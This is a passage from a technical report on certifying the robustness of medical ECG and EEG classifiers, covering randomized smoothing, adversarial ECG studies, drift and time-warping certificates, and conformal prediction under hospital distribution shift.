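where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. R limits the L2 length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings.

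Suppose the hospital scales every ECG by the same factor so that a typical recording has a standard deviation of 1, and then adds noise with σ = 0.25 to copies of the ECG from the patient with palpitations. If the model classifies 999 of 1,000 noisy copies as atrial fibrillation, the hospital can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

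Noisy copies of the original recording form a Gaussian cloud around x. If someone changes the recording by δ, its noisy copies form an identical cloud around x + δ. We know from the votes that f answers "atrial fibrillation" on a region holding at least 99% of the first cloud, but we don't know the region's shape. In the worst case, the region holds as little of the second cloud as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, this happens when the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of the second cloud is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the change. For p = 0.99, the share falls to 91% when the change has length σ, to 63% at 2σ and to one half at 2.33σ, so atrial fibrillation keeps its majority for any change shorter than 2.33σ.

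Cohen and colleagues proved that this radius is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger one from the votes alone. Earlier guarantees, including one derived from differential privacy, were looser.

Randomized smoothing doesn't require access to the network's weights or layers, so a hospital could apply it to a model it can only reach through a vendor's server. The hospital would have to either send a thousand noisy copies of each ECG, about 120 megabytes in total at two bytes per reading, or trust the vendor to add the noise.

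Smoothing also avoids a preprocessing problem that affects other certificates. Adding the noise to the raw signal makes all later filtering and normalisation part of f, so the radius applies to the recorded voltages. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which works on radio signals, confirms that filtering after the noise is added leaves the radius unchanged, while filtering before requires a bound on how much the filter can stretch distances.

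Low-pass filtering could help with ECGs. At 500 readings a second, the noise spreads evenly over frequencies up to 250 Hz, so a filter that keeps only frequencies below 40 Hz removes about 84% of its power. The noise reaching the classifier would then have a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 0.25. A hospital that could accept the loss of fine detail could raise σ to about 0.6 without making classification much harder.

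### How small a change is 0.58?

A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over 60,000 readings is about 0.0024 per reading. If one unit on the hospital's scale is 0.2 millivolts, that is about half a microvolt, whereas ECG machines often store readings in steps of several microvolts. The same radius covers larger changes per reading if they are confined to fewer readings, such as 16 microvolts in each of 50 readings (a tenth of a second in one lead).

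The hypothetical certificate at the start of this report allowed every reading to change by 0.01 millivolts. On the hospital's scale, that change has a length of about 12. Certifying it with 1,000 votes would require noise about five times as large as the ECG, and any classifier seems unlikely to detect atrial fibrillation through that much noise.

Noise of σ = 0.25 is more realistic. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tested an arrhythmia classifier on ten-second segments with added Gaussian noise, and accuracy showed no statistically significant change down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 decibels, where the noise is a quarter as large as the signal. At 6 decibels, where the noise is half as large, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.848 to 0.755 for ventricular beats. For normal beats it fell from 0.916 to 0.899, so a larger σ may reduce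 performance most on abnormal beats. However, the certified radius depends on how often the classifier gives the same answer for noisy copies of one recording, which these averages over many beats don't measure.

### What more votes buy

Even if every copy gets the same answer, a finite number of votes can't prove that p is 1. With n unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is 0.001 to the power 1/n. For 1,000 votes the bound is 0.9931, which limits the radius to 2.46σ however stable the classifier is.

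| Unanimous votes | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 108 seconds |

The times are rough estimates based on *RRISE* (2026), which gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 photographs with up to 100,000 copies each. An ECG encoder may be faster or slower.

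The later votes add little to the robustness radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces it by only about 20%.

A one-second wait is acceptable for the emergency patient's single ECG, but bedside monitoring is more demanding. If a monitor analyses a new ten-second window every ten seconds, one GPU could handle about nine patients at 1,000 copies per window. At 100,000 copies, each patient would need eleven GPUs.

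Such a monitor also issues up to 8,640 certificates a day, so 99.9% confidence in each one allows an average of nearly nine false certificates per patient per day. Reducing the chance of a false certificate to one in a million would allow only about one per patient every four months, and would lower the ceiling on the certified radius for 1,000 votes only slightly, from 2.46σ to 2.21σ.

Overlapping windows also complicate monitoring. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) explains that ordinary certificates assume a change to one input doesn't affect the predictions on others. When windows overlap, one altered stretch of signal is used in several predictions, which an attacker can exploit.

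Accepting a weaker guarantee avoids most of the sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tunes a quick test, such as a threshold on the model's confidence for one noisy copy of the input. It uses unlabelled calibration data to ensure that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs will both pass the test and have a flipped prediction. With that share set to 5%, 56% of ImageNet photographs passed the test, while full smoothing certified 70%. The method ran the network 51 times per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those runs were used to choose the answer.

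Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, the 5% is an average over all inputs and may hide failures in a rare group.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by replacing sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but a proof would need a bound on the linear approximation's error, as with the GPT-2 certificates.

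### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the majority vote g, not to the original classifier f. If a hospital certifies an ECG by smoothing but reports the answer from a single run of f, that answer has no guarantee. The two classifiers usually agree on easy recordings, but they may differ on borderline ones, where a certificate would be most useful.

If a smoothed classifier abstains on a fifth of patients, someone else has to read their ECGs, and any published accuracy should count those abstentions as failures.

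The certified radius is measured from the recording the classifier received, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than that radius, the original ECG would have produced the same answer, but a larger one may have produced a wrong answer that still receives a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate therefore can't distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. They argue that only a missing certificate is a reliable warning, and that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for a successful attack.

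Floating-point rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proof assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* constructs a case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an input change of length 0.8 flips the answer. It also gives a corrected procedure that runs at essentially the same speed.

The votes must also be independent. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) makes this point about a kind of network that reaches its answer by repeated refinement, where a shortcut such as starting each noisy copy from the result of the last one can make the votes dependent.

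### Preparing a pretrained model for noise

A network trained only on clean recordings usually does badly on noisy ones, and its votes are then split among different classes. The original remedy was to train the classifier on noisy examples. For a foundation model, that could mean repeating the pretraining, often on data the hospital doesn't have.

Denoised smoothing puts a second network, trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as f. Training a good denoiser takes work, so later researchers used existing diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise in many small steps. They pick the step whose noise level matches σ and remove all the noise at once.

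The denoised image is never perfectly clean. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that it equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. A larger σ therefore moves the classifier's input further from its training data. They address this by training the classifier on the noise patterns most likely to make it misclassify.

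On ECGs, a denoiser might also make mistakes that look like real physiology. One sign of atrial fibrillation is the absence of the P wave, a small bump before each main spike. A diffusion model trained mostly on normal rhythms might add the missing P waves, and smoothing could then certify "normal rhythm" with high confidence.

A hospital can also adapt the model itself by training only a small number of parameters, as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) proposes. The clearest medical example is *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), which works on models that match medical images with text. Such a model classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions, one for each possible answer. Hussein and colleagues freeze the model and replace the wording of the descriptions with trainable lists of numbers. Their full method combines a few-shot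 and a zero-shot version. The few-shot version adjusts the numbers using noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class. The zero-shot version needs no labels; it makes 100 noisy copies of each test image and takes one training step that pushes the model towards a confident, consistent answer.

They tested PLIP, a pathology model, on 500 images of colon tissue from nine classes, with 10,000 votes per image and 99.9% confidence:

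| Certified accuracy of PLIP | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.4% | 20.8% | 11.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 48.2% | 31.0% | 17.4% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 57.0% | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| PromptSmooth, few-shot | 78.2% | 52.2% | 26.4% |
| PromptSmooth, full | 81.8% | 74.8% | 48.4% |

The full method has the most impressive figures, but they have the weakest support. The theorem assumes that f is the same for the original input and the changed one. The full method retunes its prompts on each image, so an attacked image would get different prompts and therefore a different f, which the original certificate doesn't cover. The theorem does apply to the few-shot prompts, which stay fixed after training, so their figures are the ones to rely on.

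The results on chest X-rays were much weaker. On a pneumonia dataset with three classes, the full method's certified accuracy was 40.8% at radius 0.1 and 33.4% at radius 0.5. The second figure is about what a model would score by giving every image the same answer if the classes were equally common. Each image has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly across them shifts each value by only about a third of one brightness step. One of the conference's meta-reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, partly because attackers don't have to stay within an L2 limit.

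Certified accuracies on ordinary photographs are similar in scale. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.14 for standard smoothing, and cite 35.0% for a different network certified without sampling.

Published results can also look better than any single system would achieve. Hussein and colleagues tried four noise levels and reported the best one for each radius, but a hospital would have to choose one level for everyone. The full method classified 82.0% of the colon images correctly with the noise that worked best at radius 0.1, but only 54.0% with the noise needed for radius 1.0.

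Letting σ vary between patients can break the proof, because a small change to the recording might also change σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method uses one smoothed network to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second to classify. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their failure probabilities are added together. On small photographs, the method raised certified accuracy over earlier methods that vary the noise by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. It required about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

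### Smoothing on clinical signals

There appears to be no published smoothing certificate for an ECG or EEG foundation model. This is less certain for PPG and intensive-care records. Researchers have applied smoothing to time series, but mostly outside medicine. Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024), for example, combined it with conformal prediction for a classifier used in cars. Others have built certificates of robustness to changes in a signal's statistical features or to time-warping.

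The most detailed test on time series is *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024). It covers six public datasets of sensor, motion and simulated signals, none of them clinical, with 60 to 300 readings per recording. On CricketX, a set of motion recordings with twelve classes, a smoothed convolutional network reached 82.3% accuracy and an average certified radius of 1.46 at σ = 0.8. Spread evenly over 300 readings, that radius allows a change of 0.084 in each, about 35 times as much as in the ECG example, mostly because the recordings are shorter.

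ChlorineConcentration, a sensor dataset with three classes, was much harder. Raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the average radius from 0.14 to 3.23, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%. A network with such stable predictions and such low accuracy probably predicts the same class for nearly every input, so the average radius means little without the accuracy.

Dong and colleagues improved some results by hiding parts of each noisy recording in five different ways and combining the predictions. They used the same five patterns for every recording because the theorem requires them to be fixed, a condition that PromptSmooth's retuning breaks.

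In *CPR: Causal Physiological Representation Learning for Robust ECG Analysis under Distribution Shifts*, Jia and Liao (2025) applied smoothing to a small convolutional network on PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs. They used smoothing as a baseline for their own method, CPR, which needs only one run per recording. CPR uses a mask to separate the waves of each heartbeat from the background and trains one encoder on each. The paper states that CPR "matches the certified robustness of Randomized Smoothing".

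The evidence for this is that both methods had an F1 score of 0.632 under one attack, which adds smooth changes that resemble real heartbeats. On clean ECGs they scored 0.793 and 0.802. But Jia and Liao report no certified radius or certified accuracy for either method. The result shows that CPR withstood this attack about as well as smoothing did, which is useful if speed matters, but the two might perform differently under another attack. Training on examples of the same attack scored higher than both, at 0.712.

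An appendix offers a proof that CPR's encoder ignores any change outside the mask. The proof treats the encoder as linear, assumes that training reaches the best weights, and leaves out several of the terms that CPR trains on. One step is also wrong. Because training penalises reconstruction errors only inside the mask, the proof concludes that readings outside it do not help to reduce those errors. But readings between the waves can help to reconstruct the waves, so their weights need not shrink to zero. Even a correct proof would not cover the attack in the experiment if that attack alters the waves. CPR is therefore an empirical defence without a certificate.

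The closest EEG study uses Lipschitz bounds instead of smoothing. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports that a certificate passed for all nine people tested while an attack reduced the accuracy of EEGNet, a small EEG classifier, by 25.7%. The certificate limited how far the network's output could move without comparing that movement with the margin between the top two class scores, so it did not guarantee that the predicted class would stay the same. Smoothing avoids this problem because its radius applies to the predicted class itself.

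### The missing experiment

Computing power doesn't explain why no physiological foundation model has a certificate. Certifying 500 ECGs at four noise levels, with 10,000 noisy copies of each ECG per level, takes 20 million runs of the network, or about six hours on one GPU at the speed assumed above.

Širca and colleagues have already tested six public EEG foundation models with noise, and their tests could be extended into a smoothing experiment. This would run thousands of noisy copies of each recording through a model and count how often it gives the same output. The models would probably need some adaptation first, such as fine-tuning on noisy recordings, because most performed poorly on noise absent from their training.

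For an ECG model like ECGFounder, the researchers would add the noise to the raw voltages and test on patients whose recordings were not used in pretraining or fine-tuning. They could smooth the encoder and the classifier head together. If they smoothed only the head, which *REaaS* (2023) also describes, the guarantee would again not cover changes to the ECG itself. They should report certified accuracy for each diagnosis at several radii in microvolts, along with the original model's accuracy and the abstention rate.

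If the model tolerates noise of σ = 0.25 as well as *DeepArrhythmia*'s classifier did, 10,000 votes could certify a radius of at most 0.80. That radius is about 0.65 microvolts per reading when the change affects the whole recording, or perhaps 1.6 microvolts with the 40 Hz filter.

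## Do the guarantees cover what goes wrong with real recordings?

Current robustness certificates mostly cover changes far smaller than those that happen in a hospital. In the running example, smoothing certified the ECG of the patient with palpitations for any change of length up to 0.58. Ordinary breathing during the recording can cause a change about 150 times that length.

Suppose breathing makes the baseline, the level of the trace between heartbeats, rise and fall smoothly by 0.1 millivolts. That is one millimetre on standard ECG paper, and a cardiologist would ignore it. The root-mean-square size of such a wave is 0.071 millivolts, so across 60,000 readings its length is 0.071 × √60,000, or about 17 millivolts. On the hospital's scale, where one unit is 0.2 millivolts, that is 87. The same arithmetic works for other common faults:

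| Change to the ten-second ECG | Length on the hospital's scale | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline drifts by 0.1 mV in every lead | 87 | 150 |
| One lead reads zero throughout | 71 | 120 |
| Muscle noise of 0.02 mV in every lead | 24 | 42 |
| One heartbeat spike (1 mV high, 80 ms wide) arrives 20 ms late in one lead | 14 | 24 |

The classifier may give the same answer despite all of these changes, but the certificate provides no evidence either way. Using 100,000 votes would raise the maximum radius only to 0.95.

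### Smooth adversarial ECGs

Limiting changes by size alone also allows signals that no heart produces. Standard attacks limit how far each reading may move, but on ECGs they leave unnatural square-edged artefacts. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying single-lead ECGs. They kept a limit on size but made the changes smooth, and the network misread 74% of the test ECGs it had originally classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 altered ECGs with the originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs still belonged to the same class.

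The clinicians also tried to tell altered ECGs from real ones, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time with the standard attack and 62% with the smooth one. A limit on how much each reading can change is therefore a poor guide to how noticeable the change is.

*SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) searched for a single smooth pattern that would mislead a network when added to anyone's ECG. The pattern could be many times larger than the 10-microvolt limit common in such studies. It succeeded on 82% of ECGs with the network used to design it, and on 58% and 31% with two other types of network. In 90% of the successful attacks, the network classified the ECG as a heart attack, because the pattern resembled ST elevation, a raised segment after the main spike that is a classic sign of one.

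Larger certified radii would not solve this. ST elevation of 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts can require immediate treatment, while a baseline drift of the same size has no clinical meaning. A classifier provably stable under every change of up to 0.2 millivolts per reading would have to ignore both, and it would miss heart attacks. A useful perturbation set has to be defined by the shape of the changes as well as their size.

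Foundation models add a further risk, because many hospitals may build on the same public encoder. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked private EEG models that they could not inspect or query, using only the public encoder behind each model and a small set of labelled recordings for the same task. Across 36 combinations of task, general-purpose encoder and training method, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The drop was 31.8 points for linear classifiers on a frozen encoder and 14.0 points for fully fine-tuned models. Random noise usually had little effect.

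Freezing a public encoder is the cheapest way for a hospital to use one, but it may also be the easiest to attack, even if the hospital keeps its classifier secret. The attacker would still need to alter the recording before it reaches the model, so loose electrodes are probably a greater risk for most hospitals.

### How fragile are current models?

In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) tested four seizure detectors on three public EEG datasets under 36 altered conditions. They excluded detector-dataset pairs in which the detector had trained on the dataset or needed a different electrode layout, which left 288 results. In 89 of these, the F1 score fell by at least 0.02 and the drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Of those 89 drops, 32 came from 48 tests of deliberate attacks and 57 came from 240 tests of ordinary faults and settings.

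Many ordinary changes to the recordings, including mains filters and most kinds of slow drift, did little harm. Strong noise from a poor or drying electrode contact did the most. It cut the share of seizures found by SeizureTransformer, the winner of a 2025 challenge, from 57% to 6%. False alarms also fell, to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would notice only that there were fewer alarms.

Mohammadi and Zarei traced much of this failure to preprocessing. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation and filters the signal afterwards. If the EEG has standard deviation s and the contact noise has standard deviation n, the division shrinks the EEG by a factor of

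1/√(1 + n²/s²).

The filter then removes most of the noise, but the EEG stays too small. In a sample of twelve recordings, the median factor was 0.27, so seizures reached the network at about a quarter of their normal size. Filtering first would reduce the problem.

Foundation models also perform worse when electrodes are missing. In random-dropout tests by Širca and colleagues, even REVE, the least affected model, lost 6.8 percentage points when each channel had a 50% chance of being set to zero. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested linear classifiers on ten frozen EEG encoders, and most fell to near-chance performance when 60% to 80% of the channels were set to zero.

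The location of a fault also matters. Širca and colleagues added noise to recordings from either the part of the scalp that carries the signal for a task or a part that doesn't. With noise about 1.4 times as large as the signal, every model lost more when the noise was in the task-relevant part, where losses ranged from 2.0 points for BrainOmni to 11.3 for CBraMod. A certificate based on the total length of a change treats both locations alike.

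For ECGs, training on realistic noise recovers much of the performance lost to noise. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) added real recorded baseline wander, electrode movement and body motion to ECGs from 2,678 people. A network trained on clean ECGs lost up to 0.18 in F1 score on the noisy ones. Networks trained and tested on the same kind of noise scored less than 0.05 below the clean result.

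A model can also fail because of how a dataset was assembled, even if every recording in it is clean. EEG voltages are differences between each electrode and a reference, and laboratories choose different references. Mussabayeva and colleagues ran their link-reversing audit on EEGs in which the choice of reference was correlated with the diagnosis. The AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.22, but not for control classifiers trained without the link.

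A robustness certificate could not have revealed this shortcut, because a classifier can be stable around every recording and still base its answer on the reference. The risk also depends on the dataset. On real ECGs, the same audit found no reliance on the device for a pair of devices that had almost no association with the diagnosis.

### Certificates for drift, scaling and missing leads

Some common faults can be described with only a few numbers, which makes robustness to them much easier to certify. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) used changes to sensor signals that domain experts considered relevant, such as a linear trend, a rescaling of the whole signal and missing readings. A single number sets the size of each change.

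If a baseline drift has a known shape b and an unknown height a, it changes a recording x to x + a·b. A verifier then has to handle one varying input, a, instead of all 60,000 values in the ECG. In the 2026 verification competition, tools analysed image generators with up to 68 million parameters when only five inputs could vary. Proofs for drifts with a handful of possible shapes may therefore be feasible for an encoder the size of ECGFounder, though its architecture could make them harder.

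Smoothing works here too. Instead of adding noise to every reading, the hospital adds drifts of random height to copies of the ECG and counts the votes. The proof is the same as before, except that the radius now limits the height of the drift. If the random heights have a standard deviation of 0.5 millivolts and the lower bound on the vote share is 0.99, the certified drift is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.2 millivolts. That is about twelve times the height of the breathing drift, which was itself far too large for the ordinary certificate to cover. However, the new certificate covers only drifts of that shape, without any added muscle noise.

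Preprocessing can guarantee that a few faults won't affect the classifier. If a program first fits a fixed set of slow waves to each lead and subtracts them, adding any combination of those waves to the recording doesn't change the classifier's input. Rescaling has no effect if the program divides each recording by its standard deviation. The order of the preprocessing steps matters, as SeizureTransformer's failure shows. Removing slow waves can also distort the ST segment, so a hospital would have to check that the filter doesn't hide signs of a heart attack.

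Other faults come in a finite number of versions, and the hospital can test them all. Twelve leads can each be present or zero, which gives 4,096 combinations. Testing these would take four or five seconds at the speed assumed for smoothing. At 500 readings a second, a timing shift of up to 50 milliseconds in either direction has 51 versions, if shifts are whole numbers of readings. Testing every combination of lost leads and shifts takes about 209,000 runs, or less than four minutes, and the result is a complete proof for that set. Nineteen EEG channels have 524,288 combinations, which would take about nine minutes.

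No such formula describes how a new device or hospital changes a recording. One option is to train a second network, called a generator, to make recordings from the old device look as if they came from the new one. A few adjustable inputs control how the result varies. A verifier can then treat the generator and classifier as one network and check every setting of those inputs. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) generalises smoothing to semantic transformations of this broader kind. The proof covers whatever recordings the generator can produce, but only testing can show whether they match those from the new device.

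### Certificates for time warping

Comparing two ECGs reading by reading measures changes in timing poorly. If a heartbeat arrives 20 milliseconds late, this method compares the steep part of one spike with a different part of the other. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows each reading to match one slightly earlier or later, then adds up the remaining differences. A heartbeat that is late but otherwise identical therefore has a DTW distance close to zero.

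*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first robustness certificate for DTW. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window of a signal and raise an alarm if the score is too high. The method first smooths the score by taking its median over 1,000 noisy copies, which gives a certified radius r in the ordinary sense.

The second step converts r into a DTW radius. For reading i, let Δᵢ be the furthest the reading could move while staying within the range of values found up to w readings before or after it. Let M be the largest Δᵢ, and let R = √(ΣΔᵢ²). If r is no larger than R, there is no DTW certificate. Otherwise the certified DTW radius is

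√(M² + r² − R²) − M.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight benchmark datasets with 50 readings per window. The share of windows with a certificate ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%, and the average DTW radius from 0.011 to 0.351. They also attacked one detector with changes up to a DTW distance of 1.0. On the dataset where the DTW defence helped most, the attack reduced the undefended detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084. The score under attack was 0.948 with the DTW defence and 0.761 with ordinary smoothing.

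However, the conversion formula appears to overstate the radius. For example, if a window has 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 1, and r = 10.5, then every Δᵢ is 1, M is 1, R is 7.1 and the formula gives a DTW radius of 6.8. A second window that alternates between 1.5 and −0.5 falls within that radius, because DTW can shift it by one reading to line it up with the first, which makes their DTW distance at most 4.1. But their ordinary distance is 10.6, which is outside the region that smoothing covers, so the detector's answer could differ.

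A smaller radius of r − R would be safe, since the ordinary distance between two signals can exceed their DTW distance by at most R. The share of certified windows would stay the same, because both formulas give a positive radius exactly when r is larger than R. The attack experiments don't depend on the formula being right.

Neither version would certify anything for the running ECG. If the main spike climbs one millivolt in 40 milliseconds, it rises 0.2 millivolts over four readings, the value of w that Liu and colleagues used. A single reading on that slope therefore has a Δᵢ of at least one unit on the hospital's scale, which alone puts R above the 0.58 available from smoothing. For simple shifts of an ECG, testing every shift is the better method.

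### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that guarantees don't yet cover what goes wrong in practice, and that certificates may do harm. A hospital that believes its classifier is guaranteed against attack might neglect other protections, although an attacker can choose a kind of change that the guarantee doesn't cover. They call this "security theater". They also point out that a certified radius, the size of change a guarantee covers, means little without context, because a radius of 2 might contain every realistic recording or none besides the original.

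Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but they expect false confidence to outweigh the gain. The second is that certificates are research tools for specialists who understand the limits, and that developers can make them suitable for everyone else later. Cullen and colleagues answer that non-specialists will rely on the word "guarantee" long before then, unless researchers explain the limits now.

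*SCAR* provides some evidence for the first reply. Jia and Liao found that a network trained against ordinary small attacks also resisted their much larger smooth pattern, with 90.2% robustness. Training on the smooth pattern alone gave only 3.0% robustness against the small attacks. Training against small changes can therefore help with larger ones, but this defence was empirical, and no certificate covered the larger pattern.

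The problem of false confidence seems largely fixable. A vendor could state the perturbation set in millivolts, list common faults outside it, and report how the classifier performed on each in testing. The lack of coverage is harder to fix, because even a perfectly labelled radius of 0.58 gives a hospital almost no information about how the classifier will perform when recordings are affected by breathing, loose electrodes or a new machine.

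### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds on average over patients, rather than a guarantee of stability for one recording. It works for a model of any size and needs only the classifier's outputs and calibration patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data.

For each calibration patient, the hospital calculates a score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the classifier did badly. The hospital sorts the n patients' scores from lowest to highest and, for a 90% target, sets the threshold at the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For 999 patients, that is the 900th smallest score. When a new patient arrives, the system calculates a score for every possible diagnosis and returns the diagnoses with scores at or below the threshold.

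Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the system returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For the patient with palpitations, the classifier gives 0.65 to atrial fibrillation, 0.20 to atrial flutter (a related arrhythmia), 0.10 to frequent extra beats and 0.05 to a normal rhythm. The system returns atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, and a doctor has to decide between them.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which *WATCH* (2025) defines as having a joint distribution that doesn't change when the cases are reordered. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 999 calibration patients, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so even a bad one satisfies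 the guarantee, by returning large sets.

Coverage, the share of patients whose set contains the right diagnosis, is an average across patients, not a guarantee for each one. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of younger patients but 60% of those with pacemakers. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration groups. With any one group of 999, coverage for future patients will usually be between 88% and 92%.

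### Stronger versions of conformal prediction

Group-wise calibration calculates a separate threshold for each group, for example patients with and without pacemakers, and guarantees 90% coverage on average within each one. This requires enough calibration data from every group. If a group has fewer than nine calibration patients, the method has to return every possible diagnosis for that group to guarantee 90%. The groups can also be the labels being predicted, such as diagnoses or sleep stages. *Smarter Together* (2025) describes a sleep-staging method that aims for a chosen coverage in every stage.

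Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a hospital whose mix of patients differs from the calibration group. If people over 80 are twice as common at the hospital, the calibration scores of patients over 80 count double. This restores the guarantee if the hospital knows the right weights and the relationship between recordings and diagnoses hasn't changed. It can't help with a new device if the calibration data contains no similar signals to reweight.

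Adversarially robust versions keep the average guarantee when someone may have altered the new recording within a stated limit. With smoothing, the scores are averages over noisy copies, and a change of length ε can raise the true diagnosis's score by only a limited amount. Raising the threshold from q to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ)

makes up for the worst case, apart from a further allowance for sampling error. With q = 0.85, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the new threshold is 0.92. The patient's set would then also include frequent extra beats. This protection has the same weakness as other smoothing certificates, since a change of length 0.1 is tiny compared with a drifting baseline.

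### What happens to coverage in a new hospital

Coverage can fall sharply when patients come from a different source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from the MIMIC-IV intensive-care database, coverage fell by 57 to 76 percentage points, to below 25% for all five models.

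Brain signals differ so much between people that EEG studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared four conformal methods on EEG classification. On new patients, all four fell well short of the target coverage when distinguishing six kinds of EEG event, and less far short when separating normal from abnormal recordings. The calibration recordings seem to have come from the same pool of patients as the training data, so calibrating on separate patients might have closed part of the gap.

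In their tests, weighting did no better than the standard method, probably because the right weights are very hard to estimate for signals with so many dimensions. When they mixed all the recordings and split them at random, a method that calibrates on the most similar recordings reached 87% coverage against an 80% target, while the standard method reached only 53%. The theorem guarantees that the standard method averages at least 80% on such a split, so something may have gone wrong in the experiment, and the results for new patients are more informative.

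In intensive-care data, an average can hide failures at individual hospitals. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths among 106,488 patients from 82 US hospitals and among 58,879 patients from different units of one hospital. They grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a given measurement, since hospitals differ in what they measure. Using a separate threshold for each group instead of a single threshold brought the worst group's coverage closer to the 90% target in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

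When You and colleagues evaluated the test hospitals separately instead of pooling their patients, the improvement shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. This is partly because pooling lets differences between hospitals cancel out. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined coverage is exactly the promised 90%, though neither hospital has 90% coverage. A vendor's combined figure for all its customers is therefore weak evidence about any one of them.

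Staff can't rely on the sets growing longer as recordings get worse, either. Conformal sets depend on the classifier's probabilities, which may still strongly favor one answer when the signal is bad. Mohammadi and Zarei measured how consistently two of their seizure detectors gave the same answer when parts of the network were switched off at random. Of the 53 cases in which performance dropped materially, consistency fell in only 13 and rose in 23.

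Adaptive methods adjust the threshold after each confirmed outcome, so the prediction sets get longer after a run of misses. On business data disrupted by COVID-19, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that this restored average coverage after a severe shift but made the sets much less informative. Adaptive methods also need prompt, reliable diagnoses, and an emergency department may not have a confirmed diagnosis for weeks.

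Confirmed diagnoses also let a hospital check whether exchangeability still holds. *WATCH* explains how to test this using each new patient's rank among the scores. Too many ranks near the top suggest that the patients or the recordings have changed. The hospital can then recalibrate on its own patients, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends for each new setting. Finding 999 local patients with confirmed diagnoses could take a small hospital months, and it would have to start again after replacing its ECG machines.

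## What does a trained model reveal about the patients behind it?

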